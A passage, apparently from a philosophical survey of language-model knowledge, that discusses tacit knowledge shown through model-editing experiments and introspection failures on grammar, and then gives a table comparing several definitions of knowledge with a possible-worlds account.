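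The editing experiments also show that tacit knowledge in this sense doesn't have to be true. After an edit that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a shared mechanism produces "Rome" in answer to many different questions. The model then meets Davies's conditions for tacitly knowing that the tower is in Rome, even though it is in Paris. Budding accepts that people dispute whether "knowledge" is the right word, and mainly wants a structure that explains models' behavior and lets engineers change it. For that purpose, a mechanism that stores a falsehood matters as much as one that stores a truth. But someone deciding whether to believe the model has to add the conditions that the stored claim is true and that the model didn't come to store it by luck.

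The idea seems most natural for grammar, where it began. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reports that what models say about grammar when asked differs from the generalisations they use to produce sentences, so a tester who relied on their stated judgements would misjudge their grammar. A user who asks for a fact about a novel usually wants the stated answer, so a mechanism that never affects that answer is of little use to anyone but an engineer.

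### The definitions compared

The table compares these definitions with the version of the possible-worlds account in which a model knows that p if p is true in every relevant world compatible with the model's state.

| Definition | What it asks for | Evidence that would show it | Where it parts from the possible-worlds account |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief, strictly tested | Confidence in p and its consequences, and in nothing that conflicts with p | Consistent answers to many related questions | A lucky answer can pass, and one inconsistency is enough to fail |
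| Justified true belief | Confidence in a truth, with a source or argument for it | A statement in the training text, or reasoning that the model actually used | A source can state a truth by luck |
| Intellectual virtue | An answer that comes from good intellectual practice | Signs that the model relies on good sources and discounts bad ones | A model with reliable information may fail because it can't judge sources |
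| Prediction | Correct predictions in situations that matter | Accuracy on relevant consequences of p | Some errors are acceptable |
| Knowledge first | A mental state that is possible only towards truths | No single test, though answers that change only when real grounds are lost would help | Only something with a mind can know, and what it knows determines which worlds are open |
| Instrumental knowledge | The ability to give true answers across many tasks | Reliable answers in the area the model is used for | Information that never affects an answer doesn't count |
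| Worldly knowledge | Use of a model of how things work in order to grasp p | Correct answers about what would change if p were false, and edits to internal states that alter them | How the subject represents p matters, as well as what it rules out |
| Tacit knowledge | One internal mechanism behind the answers that concern p | Edits that change all those answers and few others | p can be false |
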